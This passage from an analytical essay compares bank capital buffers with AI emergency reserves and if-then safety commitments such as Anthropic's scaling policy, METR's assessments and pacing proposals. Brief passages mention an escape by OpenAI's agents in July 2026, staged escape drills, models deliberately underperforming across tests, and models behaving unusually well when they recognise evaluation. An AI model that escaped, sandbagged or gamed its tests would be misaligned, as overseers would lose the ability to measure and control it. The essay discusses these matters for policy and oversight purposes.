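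The Basel Committee also recommended a signal for when to raise the buffer. National authorities were to compare total private credit, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-run trend. The recommended buffer was zero until this credit gap reached 2 percentage points and then rose in a straight line to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

A gap of 6 points, for example, meant a buffer of 1.25 percent. The guide was a starting point, and authorities could use their own judgement. Still, the gap had the best record of any single indicator for predicting banking crises two or three years ahead.

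### Empty buffers in 2020

For years after the 2008 financial crisis, the signal did not indicate a need for buffers. The trend is a statistical line fitted to past data, so a big credit boom keeps pulling it up long after the boom has ended. Suppose credit rises from 100 to 180 percent of GDP, then falls to 150 after a crash, while the trend reaches 175. The gap between credit and its trend is then minus 25 points. Even if the trend rose no further, credit could grow by 27 points, a large boom in itself, before the guide recommended any buffer. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Miettinen and Nier (2025), reports that some policymakers felt unable to act while the gap was deeply negative.

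When COVID-19 arrived, around 85 countries and territories had rules for a countercyclical buffer, but only 17 had set one above zero. That count is generous, because Miettinen and Nier's chart of the 17 includes increases that authorities had announced but not yet brought into force. At the end of 2019, the European Union's buffer averaged 0.3 percent of risk-weighted assets, out of 4.0 percent for all capital buffers together, according to *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board. Early in the pandemic, euro-area authorities freed €140 billion of bank capital, but only €12 billion of it came from the countercyclical buffer.

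Some countries that had no buffers to release relaxed basic capital requirements or the accounting rules for bad loans instead. This eases the pressure on banks, but it can also hide how much they have lost.

A better measure of credit would not have solved the whole problem. Even a perfect measure of the credit gap would not have predicted the pandemic, which had nothing to do with a lending boom.

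### Holding a buffer in ordinary times

Regulators responded by asking banks to hold some of the buffer even when risk looks ordinary, at a level they call the positive neutral rate. Britain adopted the idea first. The Bank of England released its buffer after the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU and again in the pandemic, and it could not have prepared for either by watching credit. More than half of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area now do something similar. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists target rates from 0.5 percent in Greece to 2 percent in Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Poland.

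Regulators can choose a buffer rate without knowing when a crisis will begin, but they need to estimate how much banks would lose in one that began in quiet times. The Dutch central bank started from the €12 billion that the country's banks lost at the worst point between 2007 and 2016. In *From risk to buffer*, Herrera, Pirovano and Scalone (2025) modelled how much banks would amplify a shock that struck when risk was neither high nor low, and arrived at a buffer rate of 1 to 1.5 percent for the euro area.

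Caccavaio, Cascini and colleagues (2025), in *Informing the positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer using stress test data*, estimated how much banks would lose today in crises like past ones that began in calm periods. Their results were in line with the other estimates, but they depend on the crisis imagined. One extra percentage point of unemployment raises the recommended buffer by about 0.3 points. Another of the European Central Bank's methods gives a buffer of 1.1 percent to cover all but the worst quarter of outcomes for banks' profits, and 1.8 percent to cover all but the worst tenth.

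These reserves are modest. According to the Bank of England's analysis, British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely cutting lending. Regulators still intend to raise the rate further when they see danger building. The neutral rate means they start from a higher level, and banks have some protection even if regulators miss the danger. For countries with poor data, Miettinen and Nier suggest an even simpler version with only two settings, a fixed positive rate in normal times and zero in a crisis.

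A standing requirement also shifts the burden of proof. Under the original scheme, a regulator who wanted a buffer had to show that lending was excessive, often against opposition from banks and politicians who were benefiting from the boom. With a neutral rate, the buffer stays in place unless someone makes a case for removing it.

### What a release achieves and what the reserve costs

Evidence from several countries suggests that banks lend more after a release, especially those that were close to their limits. Slovenia reduced its banks' capital requirements by nearly one percentage point around the 2008 crisis. Miettinen and Nier cite research by Sivec and Volk, who found that firms received 11 percent more credit if their bank had one percentage point more spare capital after the release. Researchers found similar effects in Hong Kong, Britain and the euro area during the pandemic.

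The pandemic was an easy test of the buffers, though. Governments guaranteed loans and supported incomes, so banks lost much less than they might have, and many countries restricted dividends. One study of the EU found that buffer releases supported lending more where loan guarantees were less generous, which suggests that the guarantees do not fully explain the effect. Spain had built up a different kind of reserve before 2008. It supported lending and employment for a while, but large losses eventually used it up.

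The costs appear small if banks have time to build the buffer from profits. A Swiss study found that the buffer raised mortgage rates by 0.08 percentage points, or 160 francs a year on a loan of 200,000 francs. Studies collected by the Basel Committee put the long-run cost of one extra percentage point of capital at no more than 0.02 to 0.35 percent of GDP, depending on the study.

Suppose the chance of a banking crisis is 4 percent a year. Under the rule for standing measures, the extra capital is worthwhile at the low end of the cost range if it would reduce the damage from a crisis by 0.5 percent of a year's GDP. At the high end, it would have to reduce the damage by almost 9 percent. The smaller reduction seems easy to achieve with one percentage point of capital, but the larger one seems quite demanding, so the case for the buffer depends heavily on the lower cost estimates being right.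 Small firms that depend on a single, thinly capitalised bank may also bear more than their share of the cost.

### Reluctant banks and impatient governments

A reserve helps only if its owner is willing to use it. Banks may legally draw on most of their buffers without an official release, but they avoid doing so because supervisors would watch them more closely and investors might take it as a sign of trouble. A release removes much of that stigma because it applies to every bank at once. Even then, banks may hold back if they expect to have to refill the buffer soon. In the euro area, releases worked better where authorities convinced banks that the releases would last for some time.

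Regulators also have to decide whether a given crisis is the one they built the buffers for. Miettinen and Nier advise releasing buffers when capital requirements start to restrict lending, not merely because the economy has slowed. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, urged caution in *Effective macroprudential policy in an uncertain world* (2026), a speech on 2 December. According to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, he said that a downturn should not automatically lead to a release, and that countries should keep their buffers while systemic risk remains high. This keeps capital in reserve for a worse crisis, but a regulator who always expects a worse one will never release the buffers.

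Long periods of calm create the opposite pressure, for banks to hold less capital in the first place. In October 2026 the British finance ministry urged the Bank of England to deliver its reforms of bank capital "as quickly as possible" and asked for more proposals, stressing that the rules must be internationally competitive (HM Treasury, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)*, 2026). A month later the Bank's Financial Policy Committee planned to lower some capital floors, while warning that trouble in energy, government debt and the financing of AI could all occur at once (Financial News, *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors*, 2026).

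This isn't necessarily a mistake, since some requirements may overlap and part of the reform is meant to make buffers easier to use. The committee also kept the countercyclical buffer at 2 percent to leave banks room for unexpected shocks (Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026)). But banks and borrowers notice the cost of a buffer every year, when nobody can see the crisis it is for.

### Preparing for a bank to fail

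Banks and regulators also prepare for the day when capital runs out. In a stress test, regulators describe an imaginary recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and so on, and work out how much capital each bank would have left. The European tests assume that banks keep lending through the recession, so they show how large a buffer banks would need to do that. They show less about how one bank's troubles would spread to others.

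A resolution plan, or living will, sets out how to close or sell a large bank over a few days while customers can still make payments. It covers, for example, who takes over the accounts and which creditors bear the losses. Officials may still prefer to improvise, as the Swiss authorities did when Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023. They had a resolution plan ready but arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead.

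### What could be stored for an AI emergency

Governments and AI developers could also build up reserves before an emergency. They would release these reserves by moving people, money or computing power from everyday uses to the emergency. Copying the banks' version literally would be a mistake, because relaxing safety requirements in the middle of an AI crisis would make things worse.

| Reserve | How to build it in calm times | What release would mean |
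|---|---|---|
| Trained inspectors | Employ them on routine tests and audits | They leave routine work and investigate one dangerous system |
| Emergency plans | Agree who can disconnect a system, and rehearse it | Officials and developers carry out the plan |
| Insurance or a common fund | Developers pay in every year | The fund pays for repairs and compensates victims |
| Computing power | Developers sign over the right to a share of their chips | Safety researchers take over those chips for a fixed period |

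Computing power is the closest match to bank capital because it doesn't have to sit idle. Suppose a developer promises 20 percent of its chips to safety work for three months in an emergency, which is equal to 5 percent of its computing for the year. If an emergency has a 10 percent chance each year, the promise takes up an average of 0.5 percent of the developer's computing a year, a tenth of what a permanent 5 percent share would take. But a permanent share produces research all along, and extra chips are of little use in an emergency unless researchers already know what to run on them.

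Emergency plans cost little, and a version of the stress test would show whether they work. On an isolated network, a developer could stage an escape like that of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and record how many hours its staff take to detect it, who has the authority to shut the agents down, and whether that person can be reached at night. The results would be useful no matter when a real escape happened.

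AI companies could also write something like a resolution plan for each major model. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on a model, its developer may hesitate to withdraw it even after finding that it is dangerous. Under such a plan, the developer could list the essential customers and keep an older, better understood model ready to take over their work. Regulators could then demand a withdrawal without causing a second emergency.

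A fund would cover only the smaller disasters. If ten developers each paid in $100 million a year, the fund would hold $5 billion after five years, not counting interest. If the botnet that Amodei fears did $200 billion of damage, the fund would cover 2.5 percent of it. Insurance might do more to prevent disasters, if insurers charged careless developers higher premiums.

Experience with the credit gap is a reason to start building these reserves now, without waiting for an agreed sign of danger. Political pressure would be a problem here too, because an inspectorate that has never faced an emergency is easy to cut when budgets are tight. Its best people can also earn far more at the companies they inspect. Banks in the euro area pay fees for their own supervision, and a similar charge on AI developers would make the staff less dependent on each year's budget, though companies could still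 lobby to reduce it.

### Where AI differs from banking

A euro of capital absorbs a euro of losses from any cause, whether a property crash or a pandemic, so regulators can build a buffer without knowing what it will be for. Reserves for AI are more specialised, so whoever builds them has to guess the kind of emergency, though not its date. An expert on biological weapons may be little help against a botnet, and a plan for disconnecting one company's servers would not stop a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

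Bank buffers also grow automatically, because regulators set them as a percentage of a bank's assets. An office of 100 inspectors stays the same size while the systems it inspects multiply and become more capable. Setting the reserve as a share of developers' spending or computing power would help it keep pace, although nobody knows whether twice the computing power requires twice as many inspectors or ten times as many.

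When a solvent bank runs short of cash, a central bank can often save it by creating money and lending it the same day. No institution can train experienced inspectors or develop a reliable method of controlling AI that quickly. In an AI emergency, people may have only what they prepared beforehand, which is a reason to build larger reserves than a bank regulator would require.

Finally, countries survive banking crises and learn from them. Regulators could estimate the right buffer because they had records of what banks lost in earlier crises, and they introduced the neutral rate widely only after the pandemic had exposed the old scheme's weakness. Countries could learn in the same way from AI emergencies on the scale of the July incident, but not from a catastrophe from which people never recover. Inspectors and emergency plans are useful against such a catastrophe only if officials use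 them while the system can still be shut down.

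## Rules that tighten when a condition is met

Officials are more likely to use an emergency plan in time if they decide beforehand what will activate it. Suppose the council of a village on a river that sometimes floods rules that when the water passes 4 metres at an upstream gauge, the fire chief must clear the low streets. This is a trigger, an observable condition set in advance that brings a stricter measure into force. The council can set it without predicting the date of the next flood. A trigger has four parts: an indicator (the water level), a threshold (4 metres), a prepared response (the evacuation) and someone obliged to act (the fire chief).

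The rule works only if people can notice the condition and respond in less time than the danger takes to arrive after the condition is met. If water takes five hours to travel from the gauge to the village and the evacuation takes three, the village has two hours to spare. But if the readings reach the fire chief three hours late, the last residents leave an hour after the water arrives.

Triggers also let people who disagree about dates agree on a rule. Someone who expects dangerous AI in three years and someone who expects it in thirty can both accept that a developer must protect its models from theft once those models can help someone make biological weapons. The second person expects the rule to impose almost no burden for decades. Because the rule sets no date, nobody misses a deadline if the condition is met later than people expected.

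### From the first company policies to 2026

AI developers began adopting such rules, known in the field as if-then commitments, in 2023. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to specific dangerous abilities and committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

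An early test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring them, which put the burden of proof on anyone who thought the model was safe. But about a week before the release, the company had narrowed the stricter security standard to exclude theft by some kinds of insider.

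In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its policy now separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's October prospectus for investors as taking the same position, that Anthropic will take in outside evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

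Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise before ever having to keep it, so outsiders now have less reason to rely on its other promises. The change has a respectable reason, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, but that was just as true when Anthropic made the promise.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

One threshold that remains in the policy concerns AI speeding up AI research. Zinner explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. The first is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years of ordinary progress in one. In that case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

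Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling what the staff get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. AI systems improve through more computing power and better algorithms, and AI assistance speeds up only the work on algorithms. If both contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase ninefold to triple that progress.

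Cotra's own estimate is about tenfold, partly because faster research uses up good ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. With the equal weights above, a threefold gain in labour would speed up overall progress by only 37 percent, so staff could feel an enormous change long before the company reached its threshold.

The evidence accumulated over about three months.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR reported |
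|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report: AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus: the company may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus: this has already happened once, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR: progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before |
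| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2: this model does not itself meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR based its estimate on 11 weeks of work inside the company. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

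The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Tasks with clear right answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. However, METR had stronger evidence than it could publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

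Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, judging by the observed figures. Anthropic did not make that claim. In the filing Zinner quotes, it based its decision on its overall pace and the models it expects to build, not on the performance of its existing models.

### Acting on an expectation

A company that acts on expected progress can prepare sooner than one that waits for benchmark results, which appear only after the research that produced them. Suppose a company's models improve by 1 point a month on some index, and the pace then doubles to 2. Individual models score up to 3 points above or below the trend, so the company waits until results are 6 points above the old trend to be sure the pace has changed, which takes six months. If new safeguards take another four months to put in place, they are ready ten months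 after the pace doubled, when the models have already made twenty months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the company had correctly foreseen the change four months ahead and started then, the safeguards would have been ready when the pace doubled.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation. As Zinner notes, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the company's forecasts were among the material METR could not publish. Without a date or a number, the expectation can never turn out wrong. The company also announced it nine days before its shares began trading, and news that AI is doubling the pace of research may well attract investors, even though it may alarm regulators.

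Forecasts can also be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A rule based only on such forecasts would have taken effect late. The wording "observe or expect" is sensible because either an observation or a forecast is enough to trigger the rule.

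Whether Anthropic was right to act early also depends on what acting involves. Once the threshold is met, the company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for dangerous behaviour by human or AI insiders. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models do what people intend, and risk reports that outsiders review. None of this requires it to stop training, so a false alarm would waste some money and staff time. By the cost-loss rule, a fairly low probability is then enough to justify the response. If meeting the threshold meant halting development, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for firmer evidence, and perhaps a reason not to look for it.

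Anthropic could remove much of the problem by stating its expectation as a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that progress over the next twelve months will be at least double the baseline. If the figure were sensitive, the company could give it to an evaluator and publish it a year later.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Anthropic wrote its own threshold and also judges whether it has been met. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider what a regulator should do about a company that knows more than the regulator and has less reason to worry about harm to others. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in. "Scale" can mean how widely people use the technology or how far the company has developed it.

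In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. Scaling up is irreversible, and the company learns at least as much as the regulator, from use and as time passes. The company wants to expand more than society would like, because others bear part of the harm or because the company keeps more than its share of the gains.

Using only what it knows, the regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The company may do as it likes below the cap and pays no tax, but it may not expand past the cap.

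In one example, a technology has a 75 percent chance of being beneficial, in which case each unit of scale is worth 1 a year. Otherwise each unit does 2 of harm a year. The largest possible scale is 10, and the technology will be in use for two years. If people use it at a scale of at least 2 in the first year, everyone will know by the end of that year whether it is harmful.

| Policy | First year, on average | Second year, on average | Total |
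|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No cap, or waiting for harm | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Adaptive cap: 2 at first, then 10 if beneficial | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

Waiting for harm is no better than having no cap, because by the time harm appears the technology is already at full scale and nobody can withdraw it. The adaptive cap loses 2 in the first year and gains 4 in the second. This is another case of option value, with the regulator holding the option. Because scale can't be reversed, the regulator can respond to bad news only by not raising the cap.

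Koh and Sanguanmoo prove more generally that, whatever the company may be learning in private and however keen it is to take risks, no other cap or tax gives society a better result in the worst case. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator could do no better than choose the scale itself, and the cap achieves the same result. If the company has private information, it may stay below the cap. Since it is keener to expand than society is, any news bad enough to hold it back would also make society want to hold back. Private information can therefore only improve on the guaranteed result.

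Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) showed in *Robust Technology Regulation* that a fixed cap is the best policy only while the regulator learns nothing. Their paper also includes a strong argument against waiting for harm. In its worst case, each stretch without a disaster raises the company's confidence just enough for it to continue, although society would stop given the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural when harms are rare and extreme, as with engineered pandemics. A simple tax on research doesn't prevent the pattern and can leave society with unlimited losses, whereas a hard cap limits how far the company can go.

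These results depend on the demanding assumptions that the regulator can measure scale, calculate the right cap and enforce it perfectly, and that there is only one company, with no foreign rival. The guarantee also covers only the worst case, so a regulator who knew how companies learn might find a rule that does better on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. Those are the hardest parts for AI, where nobody agrees on how to measure scale. Still, the theorem is a good reason to give regulators their own experts, since regulators can adjust a cap only in response to what they find out.

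### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

A regulator could also limit the risk directly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, suggests capping the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, and having outside assessors judge that risk. It also estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader's development halted. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a government could promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard rate and a delay of no more than a year.

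The answer depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody knows. A company can meet a strict ceiling after a short delay if the research is productive, but otherwise it may take years, and the rival overtakes it in the meantime.

Gan considers a scenario that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, so with a year's delay the government has 30 months. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so its danger would have to be halved about 5.8 times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and the total would be 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures).

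That fits within 30 months, but if safety research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises under any policy. To finish within 30 months, safety research must be at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as Gan's central assumption. The actual minimum is higher, because the company also needs some computing power to develop the final model.

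Gan therefore tests a more practical plan. For the first 12 months, the company spends all its computing power on safety. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development schedule, a year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It spends the rest on safety.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's central assumption | Months of research needed, with all computing power on safety | Can a government keep both promises? | Risk of catastrophe under Gan's plan |
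|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.4 | No | |
| 60% | 28.7 | Unknown | |
| 69% | 24.9 | Yes | 8% |
| 100% | 17.2 | Yes | 2% |

In the scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 8 percent under the plan. This comparison slightly understates the plan's benefit, because the 75 percent figure is based on safety research being fully productive, while the 8 percent figure is based on it being only 69 percent productive. Under the plan, customers get no service for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had.

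All of these numbers are based on judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months, the year of delay and the 75 percent are the AI Futures Project's opinions. The group also believes that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from that estimate by assuming that such a regime works like a one-year pause. Other forecasters are much less pessimistic. Gan cites a group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The plan would fail even at Gan's central assumption if half of what researchers learn from early models stopped being useful for later ones.

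Two of Gan's conclusions don't depend on the exact figures. First, a strict ceiling and a short delay are compatible only if safety research reaches some minimum productivity, so a government that promises both is relying on a level of productivity nobody has measured. Second, slowing down without learning anything can be harmful, because people then spend longer with each dangerous model. In the scenario, setting minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points if the safety research achieved nothing.

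A monthly ceiling is also less strict than it sounds. Gan's ceiling is a hazard rate of 4.9 percent a month for three companies together. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be

1 − exp(−0.0492 × 30) ≈ 77 percent,

slightly more than at full speed. Gan's plan does much better because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A government that cares about the total risk should put a limit on the total as well.

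### The pacing proposals of late 2026

AI companies' November proposals are simpler than either model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei suggested requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would accompany mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days, so the 90-day wait would allow time for about one investigation of that depth, but little time to fix whatever it found. The wait would slow development moderately. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months and could do nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would lengthen to about nine months. In practice, staff could keep working with older models, so the delay would be shorter.

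The AI Futures Project has suggested a longer version, in which companies do their research with models that are nine months old. Gan simulated a 21-month lag under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The results ranged from a 36-point fall in the risk of catastrophe to a 12-point rise, because a lag slows progress mostly in the later stages, when the existing models are already dangerous. Amodei's much shorter wait would presumably change the risk less in either direction, and its value depends on what people do with the time.

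On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. If a model on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words.

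Perplexity has advantages as an indicator. A developer can measure it continuously during training, with little extra compute, before anyone has used the model. It also changes smoothly, whereas a model may fail a benchmark completely in one version and pass it in the next.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit based on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. That training can make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep making its models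 more dangerous.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but these objections are sound whoever makes them. They rule out using perplexity as the only measure, but it could still be a useful early sign that a company should begin fuller tests.

| Rule | Indicator | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Doubling in the pace of progress, observed or expected | More monitoring, security and reporting | Anthropic |
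| Amodei's plan | A much stronger model | A 60 to 90 day wait before it helps build the next | Government |
| OpenAI's proposal | Perplexity | No further progress without adequate safeguards | Companies, by agreement |
| AI Futures Project's ceiling | Estimated monthly risk | Slower development | Outside assessors, with government enforcement |

Indicators that track the danger more closely are harder to measure. Anyone with the right text can calculate perplexity, but it is a poor guide to catastrophe. A government wants to limit the monthly risk itself, but two honest assessors could disagree about that risk by a factor of ten.

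### How triggers fail

#### The indicator is poor

Bank regulators relied on a credit indicator that gave no warning for years after 2008, so most had no buffer to release in 2020. Japan's Tokai plan included a prepared response that the prime minister was ready to order, but it depended on detecting slow fault movement, which was never a proven sign of a coming earthquake.

Indicators for AI have similar weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Public data can also mislead.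 Mowshowitz observes that the faster pace at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included.

The usual remedy is to use several indicators and act when any one of them reaches its threshold. If three independent indicators each miss a real danger 30 percent of the time, all three miss it only about 3 percent of the time. But if each also gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, at least one does so about 27 percent of the time, so the remedy works best when responding to a false alarm does little harm. Indicators for AI are also not independent, so all three would miss a danger more often than 3 percent of the time. For example, a model that deliberately underperformed on one test would probably do so on the others.

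#### The condition comes to light too late

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If the models had crossed it, almost four months passed before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which at double speed is equivalent to nearly eight months of ordinary progress.

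A developer can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level it considers dangerous. If safeguards take six months to build and detection takes four, the threshold should be at least ten months of progress below that level, measured at the fastest pace the developer thinks possible. This works well if progress is steady. If progress is accelerating, nobody knows how large the margin should be, and one that seemed generous in January may be too small by July. Building the safeguards before they are needed is more reliable, but it gives up much of the saving that makes a trigger attractive.

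#### Someone games the measure

A company near a threshold can choose the test, baseline or wording that keeps it from crossing. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, the company said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little sense of how close the estimate was to two.

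Models may also distort the results by behaving unusually well when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Outside evaluators are the best remedy available, and without METR the public would not know about the 1.97. But they still depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A few weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on acceleration, though METR could disclose the redaction. A government evaluator with a legal right to see everything would depend less on that goodwill, and could tell regulators what it found while keeping trade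 secrets from rivals.

#### People change the rule when it starts to bite

A rule that tightens only when a condition is met places no burden on the organization that adopts it until the condition approaches. Then everyone who stands to lose from the stricter rule has a reason to reopen it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before a model would have to meet it, and dropped its promise to pause while it was racing against rivals. It also updated its threshold for automated research between its two risk reports of 2026, months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

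A company may change a rule to evade it, or because it has learned something. Early thresholds were guesses, and companies should improve them as they learn. The timing of a change helps to show the reason for it. A change made two weeks before a threshold matters deserves suspicion, but if the company made it two years before, it probably reflects new knowledge. Companies could therefore promise to delay any loosening of a rule by six months, and to have outside reviewers publish an opinion on it before it takes effect. This would burden companies little, although they could drop the promise too.

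Law is a stronger remedy because a company can't repeal it alone. It also binds rivals, which removes the company's best excuse for backing out. California's SB 53 provides only part of this, since it requires developers to follow their published thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are. Legislators can also give way under pressure, as bank regulators sometimes do.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem suggests how to write a rule that lasts. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, their adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best worst-case guarantee that the regulator never has reason to abandon later. At each point, the cap is what the regulator would choose afresh given the evidence so far. A rule that demands an indefinite halt regardless of what people have learned since is much more likely to be abandoned when it takes effect.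 But the theorem assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, and an election can change them.

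## Dividing effort among early and late arrival dates

A student choosing a degree or a donor choosing what to fund has to commit years or money before knowing when transformative AI will arrive, while a regulator can write a rule that takes effect only when a specified condition is met. A PhD begun in 2026 may be of little use if transformative AI arrives in 2028, as may a plan designed around today's AI companies if it arrives in 2040.

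### Planning for the whole range of dates

In the essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should prepare for every date that has a reasonable chance of being right. They should put somewhat more effort into preparing for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little of this hedging, while people who already work on AI safety may do too much, to the point of betting that AI will come soon.

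Ord particularly wants to defend projects that take five years or more. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to write it, publish it and reach readers. Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book would otherwise be worth 100, and would be worth nothing if it came too late, its expected value is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

Compared with a series of articles that would have their effect at once, the book is the better choice if it would achieve more than 1.25 times as much. For someone who sees even odds of AI within five years, it would have to achieve twice as much. Ord thinks a long project can lose half its value in this way and still be the right choice if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

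Few people have an option that good. Ord also accepts that AI safety work may be worth more now, while few people are doing it, than later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing late. If the same help is worth twice as much today as in five years, the book has to achieve 2.5 times as much as the articles. Ord guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to pay off, and that was someone's best before these adjustments, remains the best about half the time after them.

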